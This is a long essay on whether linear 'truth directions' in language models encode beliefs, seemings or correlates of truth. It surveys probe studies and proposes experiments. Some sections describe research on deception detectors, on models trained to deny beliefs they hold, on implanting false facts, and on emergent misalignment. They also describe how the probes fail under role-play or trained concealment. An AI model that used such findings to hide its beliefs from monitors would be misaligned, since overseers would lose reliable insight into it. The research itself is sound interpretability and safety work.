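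But the way they trained the probes could produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and statements with invented names at (0, −2), so that true and false are exact opposites. The arrow from the average of the other two classes to the true statements is (1.5, 1), and the matching arrow for false statements is (−1.5, 1). The angle between them is about 113 degrees rather than 180 because both arrows also point away from the invented names. The new method also has to separate the informative words from the rest of the sentence. This gives its arrows something else in common, which may explain why they were less opposed than those of the simpler probe.

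It is also doubtful that the "neither" class captures the absence of a seeming. The probe finds a distinctive signal for statements about Staakess, but a model might produce that signal just because the words are unfamiliar. A hard sum can seem neither true nor false to someone who knows all the symbols. Sums that a model can solve only by writing out the steps would therefore make a better test. If truth directions encode seemings, these sums should score low for both truth and falsehood when the model first reads them, and the true ones may still score low for truth after the model has accepted the result.

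### How a seeming can rest on a cue

A truth direction could encode seemings even if, as someone who favours the correlate reading might argue, its signal depends only on a cue, such as how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. Human seemings also depend on cues. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others were new. People came to rate the repeated statements as more likely to be true, although they had learned nothing about them except that they had seen them before. Many later experiments have found this illusory truth effect.

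The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Ease can have this effect without repetition. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge statements true when they were shown in colours that made them easier to read. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five things that people check when they evaluate a claim, which are whether it fits what they already know, is internally consistent, has evidence behind it, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. People can make each check carefully, by looking at the details, or quickly, by noticing how easily they process the claim, and ease favours acceptance on all five. *Judging Truth* adds that people start with a bias towards accepting claims, because most of the claims they meet are true, and sometimes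 compare a claim with what they remember.

Psychologists disagree about how knowledge and ease of processing interact when people judge whether a statement is true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people with relevant knowledge, and proposed that people rely on ease before knowledge. A later reanalysis found that a model in which knowledge comes first fitted the existing data about equally well. Researchers can't directly observe the order in people, but they could compare the layers at which a language model represents how predictable a statement is and whether it agrees with what the model has learned.

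Philosophers, for their part, dispute whether beliefs based on ease are justified. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach approach the question with Bayes' theorem and the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 30% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones are easy to process. The probability that an easy statement is true is

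(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

If falsehoods circulated more widely and the two percentages were reversed, the probability would be 0.25. On this view, whether people may rely on ease depends on where they get their information. A phenomenal conservative like Huemer would say that a claim's seeming true gives a person some justification for believing it in either environment, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Learning that the claim seems true only because they have heard it repeatedly might be such a reason.

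Both sides can accept that a repeated falsehood seems true. They disagree about whether that seeming justifies believing it. A truth direction could therefore depend entirely on a cue such as repetition and still encode a seeming, as long as it encodes the appearance of truth and not just the cue.

An experiment by Christian Unkelbach (2007) shows that ease of processing doesn't always make a statement seem true. He taught people that statements in easily readable colours tended to be false and those in less readable colours true. They then treated ease as a sign of falsehood even in statements that were easy to process for a different reason, though these were presumably just as easy as before. Researchers could test a language model similarly by giving it many examples in which the most predictable statements are false. If the truth direction still followed predictability, it would probably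 encode the cue, but if it reversed along with the model's judgements, it would be closer to a seeming or a belief.

Marks and Tegmark's results on negated statements make it unlikely that truth directions simply encode ease, since the true statements tended to be less predictable than the false ones. Subtler cues could still be involved, and some of them might be good evidence of truth.

### Seemings produced by training

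Illusions come from the ordinary workings of the mind, whereas the signals in a language model come from training on an enormous amount of text. This difference doesn't rule out that the signals are seemings, because people also acquire seemings through training. *Skilled Seemings* (De Cruz, 2017) gives the example of chicken sexers, who see a difference between male and female day-old chicks that other people can't see. Similarly, an experienced mechanic can look at an engine and get a sense of what is wrong with it. De Cruz calls these skilled seemings and argues that they differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect how far we should trust them.

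Seemings that depend on skill tend to be narrow. A gemologist who can distinguish similar stones by their lustre has no advantage in telling similar orchids apart. If the signals in models are like this, it isn't surprising that probes trained on one subject often fail on another. But that would also make the seeming interpretation harder to test, because almost any pattern of transfer would be compatible with it.

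Skilled seemings are also more sensitive to what a person believes. Art critics called the colours in Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers magnificent, then found them lifeless once he revealed the forgery. When researchers dyed white wine red, expert tasters described its smell with words they normally use for red wine, such as "prune" and "chocolate". These experts' seemings evidently changed with their beliefs, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even when people know that the lines are equal. So a truth signal could encode a seeming even if it changed as soon as the model learned that a statement was false.

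Attention also matters. De Cruz describes an experiment in which brain areas associated with expertise in cars were much less active when car experts had to attend to pictures of planes. Similarly, a model may not have the same truth signal when it is checking a statement as when it is doing something else with it.

People can gain new seemings without long practice. *Forming Impressions* argues that a novice can come to share an expert's intuition about a problem after an explanation, while expert perception takes time to develop. Bengson also allows that some intuitions come only after sustained thought. If truth directions encode seemings, a proof in the prompt might therefore make a theorem seem true to a language model without further training.

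Training can also produce seemings that track nothing. Aura readers practise seeing coloured halos around people, but in controlled tests they couldn't use these to detect people hidden behind screens. De Cruz therefore thinks we shouldn't trust a seeming just because an expert has it. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, De Cruz looks at whether experts with different training reach the same conclusions, and whether they make successful predictions. We could assess truth directions the same way. Agreement between models trained on much the same text would be weak evidence of reliability, because they could all have learned the same mistakes.

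### Information that never becomes an appearance

Apart from the belief reading, the most serious rival to the seeming reading is that truth directions encode information below the level of appearances. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one example, the psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of or behind the rest. The viewers could say that it looked nearer or further away, but not why. Their visual systems must have registered how far the dots had shifted, but the viewers had no beliefs about the shift.

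Stich argues that such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People are normally aware of what they believe when they attend to it, but they have no such access to the shift between the two images. Beliefs also combine freely in inference. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but you won't if your brain merely stores the rule and uses it to understand sentences.

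A subdoxastic state is not a seeming either. In Julesz's experiment, some dots appear nearer to the viewer, and the information about the shift only helps to cause this appearance. A truth direction could likewise encode information that the model uses to classify statements, without the statements appearing true to the model in any sense.

Isolation from beliefs doesn't by itself show that a state is subdoxastic, because seemings are partly isolated too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. But the way something looks can enter into almost any inference. A subdoxastic state leads directly to only a narrow range of beliefs, and few beliefs can change it.

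Researchers could test this by telling a model that the password is "blue" if Riga is in Latvia and "red" otherwise, shifting the activation for "Riga is in Latvia" along the truth direction, and asking for the password. If the shift changed the answer under many arbitrary rules like this one, the signal would have the wide influence that seemings and beliefs have. If it changed only TRUE and FALSE labels, it would look subdoxastic. Current evidence leans towards a narrower influence, since interventions have had large effects on labelling in some models but very small ones on recalling facts.

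Asking the model about the statement directly might not help. In another of Stich's examples, men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when her pupils were enlarged, but usually couldn't identify any difference from the original. Some might have noticed if asked about the pupils, but Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief instead of revealing one they already had. Asking a model whether a statement is true could likewise cause it to form a verdict it hadn't formed while only reading.

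Philosophers disagree about how much each of Stich's two differences matters. Gilbert Harman held that any state that serves as a premise in an inference is a belief, even a stimulation of the retina. On that view, a truth signal that a model used in inference would be a belief, no matter how narrow its influence. Stich replied that states other than beliefs can also enter into inferences. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, questions the importance of inference by imagining someone who can consciously judge that a grammatical rule holds but never draws the conclusions that follow from it.

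If conscious access matters most, the problem is much harder for language models. Researchers have found that some models can occasionally report a concept added to their activations. They could add a truth direction while a model reads a neutral statement, then ask the model whether anything about the statement has changed. A correct report would be evidence that the model can use the signal for more than classifying statements, but it wouldn't establish that the model was conscious of anything.

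## What happens when the context, a role or training says otherwise

Most of the experiments described so far used sentences on their own, where what a model believes, what appears true to it and the usual correlates of truth nearly always agree. Researchers can separate the three by giving the model a reason to treat a sentence differently, such as other sentences placed before it, the role of a character who would disagree with it, or training on text that contradicts it.

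Suppose you believe a café is open on Sundays. You should change your mind if a notice on the door says it's closed, but not because of a notice about bicycle parking or because you are playing a character who thinks the café is closed. Similarly, if a truth direction encodes what a model believes, a statement's position along it should change in response to relevant evidence, but not in response to irrelevant text or because the model is playing a role.

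A seeming, too, should persist when the model plays a role, but it may also persist despite contrary evidence, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. It may change with things that have no bearing on the truth, such as how easy a statement is to read. A correlate should change with whichever cue it depends on. For example, a direction that tracks which answer is most likely in the context should reverse when a role makes the false answer more likely.

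A character the model plays might have beliefs of its own, like the separate agents that Goldstein and Levinstein suggested. A signal that changed with the role could then encode the character's beliefs. This would make the belief reading compatible with some results that seem to count against it, but also much harder to test.

### Premises that should and shouldn't matter

Schouten and colleagues put a premise before a conclusion and measured how a probe's output for the conclusion changed. Some examples came from picture captions. In one, the premise was that it was correct to describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the conclusion was that it was correct to say "The children are wet." Other examples came from school science questions. In one, the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the question was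 whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June.

Each example had five versions, in which the premise was described as correct, described as incorrect, replaced with random characters, replaced with an unrelated premise, or left out. The models were two sizes of Llama-2 and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them instruction-tuned.

The probes responded to relevant premises. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained on science questions without premises gave an average score of 0.78 to answers that followed from the premises and 0.24 to answers that contradicted them. When the prompt labelled the same premises as incorrect, the averages moved closer together, to 0.59 and 0.41.

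But irrelevant text also changed the probe's output. Schouten and colleagues measured this error as a fraction of the relevant premise's effect. Suppose a probe gives a conclusion 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after a relevant premise. If an unrelated premise moves the output from 0.5 to 0.35, the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. An error of 1 would mean that the irrelevant text moved the output as far as the relevant premise did. The same logistic regression probe had an error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises.

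Reading a line of gibberish shouldn't move a belief that far. The result fits a seeming or a correlate better, but some of the error probably comes from the probe rather than the model. Training the probe on examples that included premises lowered its scores to 0.52 and 0.58. The scores also don't measure the direction of movement, so random characters could have pushed some conclusions up and others down, while the relevant premises mostly pushed them the right way.

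Two further scores concern premises that the prompt calls incorrect. A model that accepts this label should give the conclusion no higher a probability than it would without the premise. A model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore the label, because New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the prompt. Suppose again that the output is 0.5 without the premise and 0.8 with it, and 0.6 when the prompt calls the premise incorrect. The first standard requires 0.5, so the error is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. The second requires 0.8, so the error is 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67, and a probe that responds to premises cannot score zero on both.

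On the science questions, the logistic regression probe scored 0.21 by the first standard and 1.36 by the second, so it mostly followed the claims in the prompt. This tendency was stronger in the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo than in those of the untuned version. This counts against the view that the probe tracks belief, because someone who knows where New York is won't change their mind when a worksheet puts it somewhere else. They can still work out what would follow if the worksheet were right, and the probe may be picking up something similar in the model.

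The final experiment tested whether the direction plays any part in inference. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues kept the words of the premises the same but moved their activations towards the false end of the direction. Probe outputs fell for conclusions that followed from the premises, by up to about ten percentage points, and rose for conclusions that contradicted them. So one statement's position along the direction affects the position of another that depends on it, which is good evidence against a correlate of truth that has no effect on inference. The result doesn't favour belief over seeming, since people draw inferences from both. Schouten and colleagues also made the edit at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so they may have changed what the model took the prompt to claim rather than whether the model accepted the claim.

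### Conversations that reverse the direction

A longer context can change a probe's output substantially. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on yes-no questions at different points in a conversation. They supplied each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". The margin is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the margin is 3.5 if "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1.5. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answer higher.

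Lampinen and colleagues first gave the model a prompt saying it was opposite day, followed by a couple of reversed answers. The margin on basic science questions became negative, and the model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. The direction had apparently encoded the answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what was actually true, so that the new direction wouldn't reverse whenever an instruction reversed the answers.

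The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one script, the assistant discussed whether it was conscious, and in another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either script, but after reading them as its own past messages, it had negative margins on questions about the topic under discussion. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. The margins on general questions stayed roughly the same, so the probe hadn't stopped working on long texts. A conversation about consciousness in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect.

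The scoring of the consciousness questions is debatable, since the researchers counted "no" as the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

Mentioning strange ideas wasn't enough to reverse the direction. After a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the margins on questions about it hardly changed. The role the model plays seems to matter more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange in which the assistant criticized its earlier claims about chakras partly restored the margin.

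People's beliefs don't normally alternate like this. Their seemings might, to some extent, because each side of a debate can seem convincing while it is speaking. But the simplest explanation is that the direction encodes what the current speaker would say is right, which is a correlate of truth as long as the speaker is a well-informed assistant. Lampinen and colleagues also favor role-play over changing beliefs as an explanation. They tested only a handful of conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

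Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was even less reliable. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that was at least 90% accurate on general questions in an empty conversation. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than guessing, even on general questions. The effect of an intervention could also reverse. Adding the same direction pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation but towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though this reversal didn't happen after the conversation about consciousness.

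It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a prompt has given it a role to play or changed what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. It was then very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, though convincing evidence could do so. Gemini gave up the claim more easily when the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself.

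This is plausible, because a model has few other ways to find out which model it is, and developers do put such facts in prompts. Gemini reacted differently when prompts gave it a far-fetched identity, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House. When Smith and colleagues told it "You can stop roleplaying now", it almost always went back to identifying as Gemini. So one way to interpret a truth signal is to check whether it changes only when the model also stands by the claim under questioning.

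### Falsehoods that a historical figure would accept

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made this comparison with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they used 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin in 1882, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, a general tendency to score falsehoods higher would affect both sets equally, so a difference between the sets would point to an effect of the persona.

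The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the outputs so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A prompt describing the persona alone made the model identify itself as that person every time. The prompt also lowered probe scores for every kind of statement, but less for falsehoods that the persona would have accepted.

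Even this small effect may have little to do with the particular persona. Sturgeon and colleagues also induced personas by putting biographical facts in the context without naming the person. On Llama, the gap between the two sets of falsehoods was about three-quarters as large with facts about other people as with facts about the right person, and more than a third as large with encyclopedia facts. On Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, only facts about the right person had the expected effect.

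They then compared three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Character training was more thorough. It taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook, then to describe itself as that character. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training.

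To see how committed the models were, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement. In one test they replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and in another they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14 | 35 |
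| Character training | +0.124 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The shifts aren't directly comparable. The figures for persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment are changes from before training to after it. The character training figure is how much further the falsehoods the persona would accept moved than the ones it would reject. It comes from layer 30, but the layer 56 figure of +0.201 is more trustworthy, because at layer 30 a probe trained on plain text could not separate true statements from false ones in chat format. The emergent misalignment figure is also for different falsehoods, namely denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

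After persona fine-tuning, the model almost always spoke as Darwin or Curie, but its truth signal hardly changed and it usually abandoned the character's false claims when challenged. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't just encode what the model is inclined to say. The result fits the belief reading, on which the model is playing a part, but it fits the seeming reading equally well, because a claim about the aether could still seem false to a model that had learned to assert it.

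Character training raised both the claims' probe scores and the model's commitment to the claims, as the belief reading predicts. The two were also modestly related within the persona fine-tuned models, which stood by about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Emergent misalignment complicates this picture. The misaligned models stood by falsehoods of every kind, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had barely changed. They may just have become less likely to retract any claim, so standing by a claim is not a reliable sign of believing it. The shift in scores for statements about historical atrocities is also odd, because training on bad medical advice gives a model no evidence about history. Training can presumably change beliefs without giving good reasons, as propaganda does. But some of the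 statements were value judgements, such as that Stalin was a great leader, and their scores would also shift if the direction encoded whether a claim is acceptable. Acceptability can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for outright denials of atrocities, which are factual claims, shifted by about the same amount.

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether the truth direction might encode what people of a persona's time accepted. They trained another probe to separate falsehoods the persona would have accepted from those it would have rejected, with 95% accuracy. The probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction).

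Ying and colleagues showed that a right angle alone is weak evidence that two directions encode different things, but the truth probe's scores support the same conclusion. On the probe's original scale, the average score was −1.10 for falsehoods accepted in that era, −0.97 for falsehoods rejected then, and +0.41 for truths accepted then. So the model represents what people used to believe, but the truth direction largely doesn't track it. This rules out one of the correlates that Levinstein and Herrmann worried about, but not acceptance by present-day experts, who reject both sets of falsehoods.

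Most of the shift caused by character training seems to concern truth, or at least whatever the truth direction encodes, and not just the era's beliefs. When the researchers removed the separate direction for the era's beliefs from the activations, 61% of the shift remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen.

### Probes that follow the role

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly measured how a model in character reads statements that someone else supplies. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models write the falsehoods themselves. They used 15 personas who contradict well-known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models. Half are in character, and the rest are truthful answers that the models gave to the same questions when responding as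 ordinary assistants. An answer counts as false if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant.

They tested eight existing probes, most of them designed to detect lies or deception. In the first test, they kept each answer with the prompt that had produced it. A probe could do well on this by detecting whether the prompt contained a persona, so in the second test they put both answers after the persona prompt. For example, a prompt telling the model to play a flat-earther might be followed by either "Yes, the Earth is a globe" or a denial.

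Three more tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** the context contained wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer likelier than the right one.
- **The persona's belief:** the prompt gave the model a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the choice was between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

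The table shows how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the probe tended to rank the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
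| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New training mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

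Several probes that scored well in the first column had evidently learned to recognize prompts. The probe that used the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers came after the same persona prompt. Such failures were often worse on the two Gemma models.

The compliance scores are the best evidence in these experiments for the correlate reading. The truth direction in the second row, which is much like Marks and Tegmark's and was trained on both plain and negated statements, ranked the true answer above the false one only about a tenth of the time. Its training data can explain this, because in chat format the user asked the model to state a fact, so every false statement also failed to do what the user wanted.

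But the direction can't encode compliance alone. When a persona's prompt calls for a false answer, the truthful answer is the one that doesn't comply, yet this probe still ranked the answers correctly 89% of the time. The direction probably mixes truth with compliance, and the bracket test makes compliance very prominent.

von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe in the last row by adding a third kind of example to plain and negated statements. In these examples, the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, and the labels still followed the facts. Obeying the instruction therefore went with falsehood there. The perfect scores on the last three tests aren't surprising, since the researchers had designed the training data to remove those problems. The 0.98 on answers under the same persona prompt is more impressive, and the score was at least 0.90 on both persona tests in all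 three models.

So a model playing a flat-earther still has something in its activations that separates true answers from false ones. We'd expect this if the model were acting a part while its beliefs, or how things seem to it, stayed the same. But the test measures only how well the probe ranks answers, so it doesn't show that the model uses this information while in character.

The result is hard to reconcile with the reversals in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on examples in which a prompt reversed the right answers, and both groups tested Gemma 3 27B, so neither that kind of training nor the model explains the difference. The length of the conversation might explain it, since a one-line prompt asks the model to play a part, while a long script shows it having already made the claims over many turns. The two groups also used different questions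 and read the activations at different positions. Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would help to settle this. If it still favoured the true answers there, the earlier reversal would be evidence about one imperfect direction, not about the model's beliefs.

### Facts implanted by training

A direction that encodes beliefs should stay the same when a model plays a role, since the role leaves the model's knowledge in place, but should move when training changes what the model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law).

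They compared three methods. The first put the most convincing prompt they could find before each question. The second edited the parts of the network that seem to store a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that presupposed the fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They measured how deeply the model believed a fact by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to the fact under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For instance, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when asked to program a smart oven.

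Models given the false facts in a prompt often used them in related tasks, but tended to abandon them when another model argued against them. Probes could also still distinguish these facts from genuine knowledge. Models trained on the documents usually defended the more plausible facts, sometimes trying to persuade the model arguing with them, and their activations for these facts resembled those for true statements. Direct editing did poorly on all of these tests.

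The truth signal therefore changed when the model used and defended a claim in ways that suggested it had accepted the claim, but not when it was only going along with a prompt. This is some of the best evidence that truth directions encode beliefs. It also counts against the idea that the direction tracks which statement is most likely in the context, since a persuasive prompt makes the false statement more likely too.

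This result has other possible explanations. Training on 40,000 documents makes a claim familiar as well as believed, so a direction that encoded long-term familiarity would also change. We would expect the same change if the direction encoded how true a claim seems, because repetition makes statements seem truer to people.

A premise in the prompt shifted the output of Schouten and colleagues' probes, whereas Slocum and colleagues' probes still classified a false fact in the prompt as false. This may be because most of the premises were either true or about a picture on which the model had no other information, while the false facts usually contradicted what the model had learned. People similarly accept a stranger's description of a photograph more readily than a stranger's claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This explanation doesn't fit the science premises that the prompt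 falsely called incorrect, since the probes largely followed the prompt there.

The absurd facts were harder to implant. After training, the model would use the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Probes could also still tell such facts from genuine knowledge. Perhaps the law still seemed false to the model, even though it had learned to use it. But the model hadn't firmly accepted the law, so a direction that encoded belief could give the same result.

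Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two approaches by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a special tag before the documents that assumed it. They then tested the model with new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model treated the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time, because it nearly always mentioned the fact's source. After training on 10,000 facts, this rose to 86%.

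They used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network would make more likely later on, and they counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the results. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it was empty. In the trained model, false facts in the tag produced no more of these words than true ones did. The lens doesn't depend on labelled true and false statements, so it avoids the worry that a probe has learned some accidental feature of its training data. Like the probe results, these counts suggest that a model can answer as if a claim were true while still representing it as false, and that training can remove the sign of falsity.

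However, removing that sign doesn't make the model hold firmly to the claim. When a user questioned the answer and cited authoritative sources against it, the trained model gave up the claim more often than a model trained on documents about that one claim. Someone absorbed in a novel neither believes the events nor keeps noting that they are untrue. The trained model may be in a similar state, in which the claim appears true as long as nobody challenges it.

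Probes can also be less accurate on models whose beliefs come from training. In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they denied when asked, such as that the user was a woman, and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. One probe's median accuracy was 85% on models that a prompt had told to lie, but 52% on the trained models. Another probe's fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

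## Statements that look true and are known to be false

The experiments on role-play and training rarely separated belief from seeming, because whatever changed what a model accepted could also have changed how things seemed to it. Belief and seeming differ most clearly when a subject rejects a statement that still seems true, as Bealer does with the naive comprehension axiom. Such a statement falls on the false side of a truth direction if the direction encodes belief, but can stay on the true side if it encodes seemings.

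The bat-and-ball problem gives a simpler example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The statement "The ball costs 10 cents" looks true but is false, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

People who get the bat and ball problem wrong usually answer 10 cents. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 53.2% of online participants gave that answer, 43.5% gave the correct answer of 5 cents and only 3.3% gave any other answer. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* summarizes 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick, who found that nearly half of online participants still answered 10 cents after learning that it was wrong.

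Those participants may have believed the answer, so they aren't clear examples of persistence. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, offer better evidence. People were slower and less accurate at verifying scientific statements that clash with intuition, such as "bubbles have weight", than closely matched statements that don't. An old intuition apparently keeps interfering after people have learned the science.

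The answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may also not be an intellectual seeming, though this is debatable. Byrd reports that most people seem to reach it by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, often knowingly. On Bengson's account, seemings are presentations, which people don't consciously form on the basis of other mental states, so for people who know they are subtracting, the answer may just be a careless inference. Researchers should therefore use several kinds of false statements that look true.

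### Reading the same statement at three points

The researcher would first fit a mass-mean probe to ordinary true and false statements, with no traps among them. The model would then read the problem and the sentence "The ball costs 10 cents." The researcher would record the activation at the full stop at three points:

1. Before any reasoning, with the sentence straight after the problem.
2. After the model has worked out in writing that the ball costs 5 cents.
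3. After a warning, in a new conversation, that "10 cents" is a well-known wrong answer to this problem.

A follow-up question in a separate copy of each conversation tests which answer the model accepts. If the model has rejected 10 cents as the price of one ball, it should say that three balls cost 15 cents, not 30. This test matters most after the warning, because models often defer to claims in a prompt. Xu and colleagues found that they did so when other agents agreed on a wrong answer.

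Added text can shift the probe's score for every statement, so the tempting answer needs a comparison at each point. An ordinary wrong answer, such as 15 cents, would do. Let the gap be the score for "10 cents" minus the score for "15 cents". Then

persistence score = gap after rejection / gap before reasoning

A score of 1 means that the tempting answer stands out as much as it did at first, and 0 means that it scores no higher than any other wrong answer.

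Suppose activations had one coordinate for how true a statement appears and another for the model's verdict. Ordinary truths lie at (1, 1) and ordinary falsehoods, including "15 cents", at (−1, −1). The mass-mean direction is then (2, 2), which mixes appearance with verdict. "10 cents" starts at (1, 1), because the model accepts it, and moves to (1, −1) when the model rejects it. Its projection falls from 4 to 0 while that of "15 cents" stays at −4, so the persistence score is 4/8 = 0.5. The score would be 1 for a direction that tracked only appearance and 0 for one that tracked only the verdict. Researchers usually fit probes to statements on which appearance and verdict agree, so an intermediate score is quite likely.

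The correlate reading makes different predictions for different cues:

| Point | Belief | Persistent seeming | Correlate: words shared with the problem | Correlate: likelihood in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | True side if the model accepts 10 cents | True side | True side | True side |
| After the derivation | False side | Well above "15 cents" | True side | False side |
| After the warning | False side if the model accepts the warning | Well above "15 cents" | True side | False side |

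The test needs controls for word overlap, which would produce much the same pattern as a persistent seeming, and for likelihood in context, which would produce the same pattern as belief.

To test for word overlap, the researcher could add "The bat costs 10 cents." It uses the same words but tempts nobody, so a high score would suggest that the probe is detecting the words. Psychologists have also designed useful comparisons. *Adieu Bias* describes a park with 140 adults and children, in which there are 100 more adults than children. The correct answer is 20 children, the tempting one is 40, and the other options include 60. Deleting "more than" makes the tempting answer correct and barely changes the wording. If the probe still didn't classify "40 children" as true, it would be no use for problems of this kind.

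To control for plausibility, the researcher could record the probability that the model assigns to each statement at each point, and compare statements with similar probabilities. A second probe, trained on likely and unlikely text as Marks and Tegmark's control was, should not give the same pattern. The numbers and objects should also be new, since models have probably read the original puzzle many times. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a variant in which a potato costs $1 more than a camera and the two cost $1.40 together. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the right answer is 20 cents.

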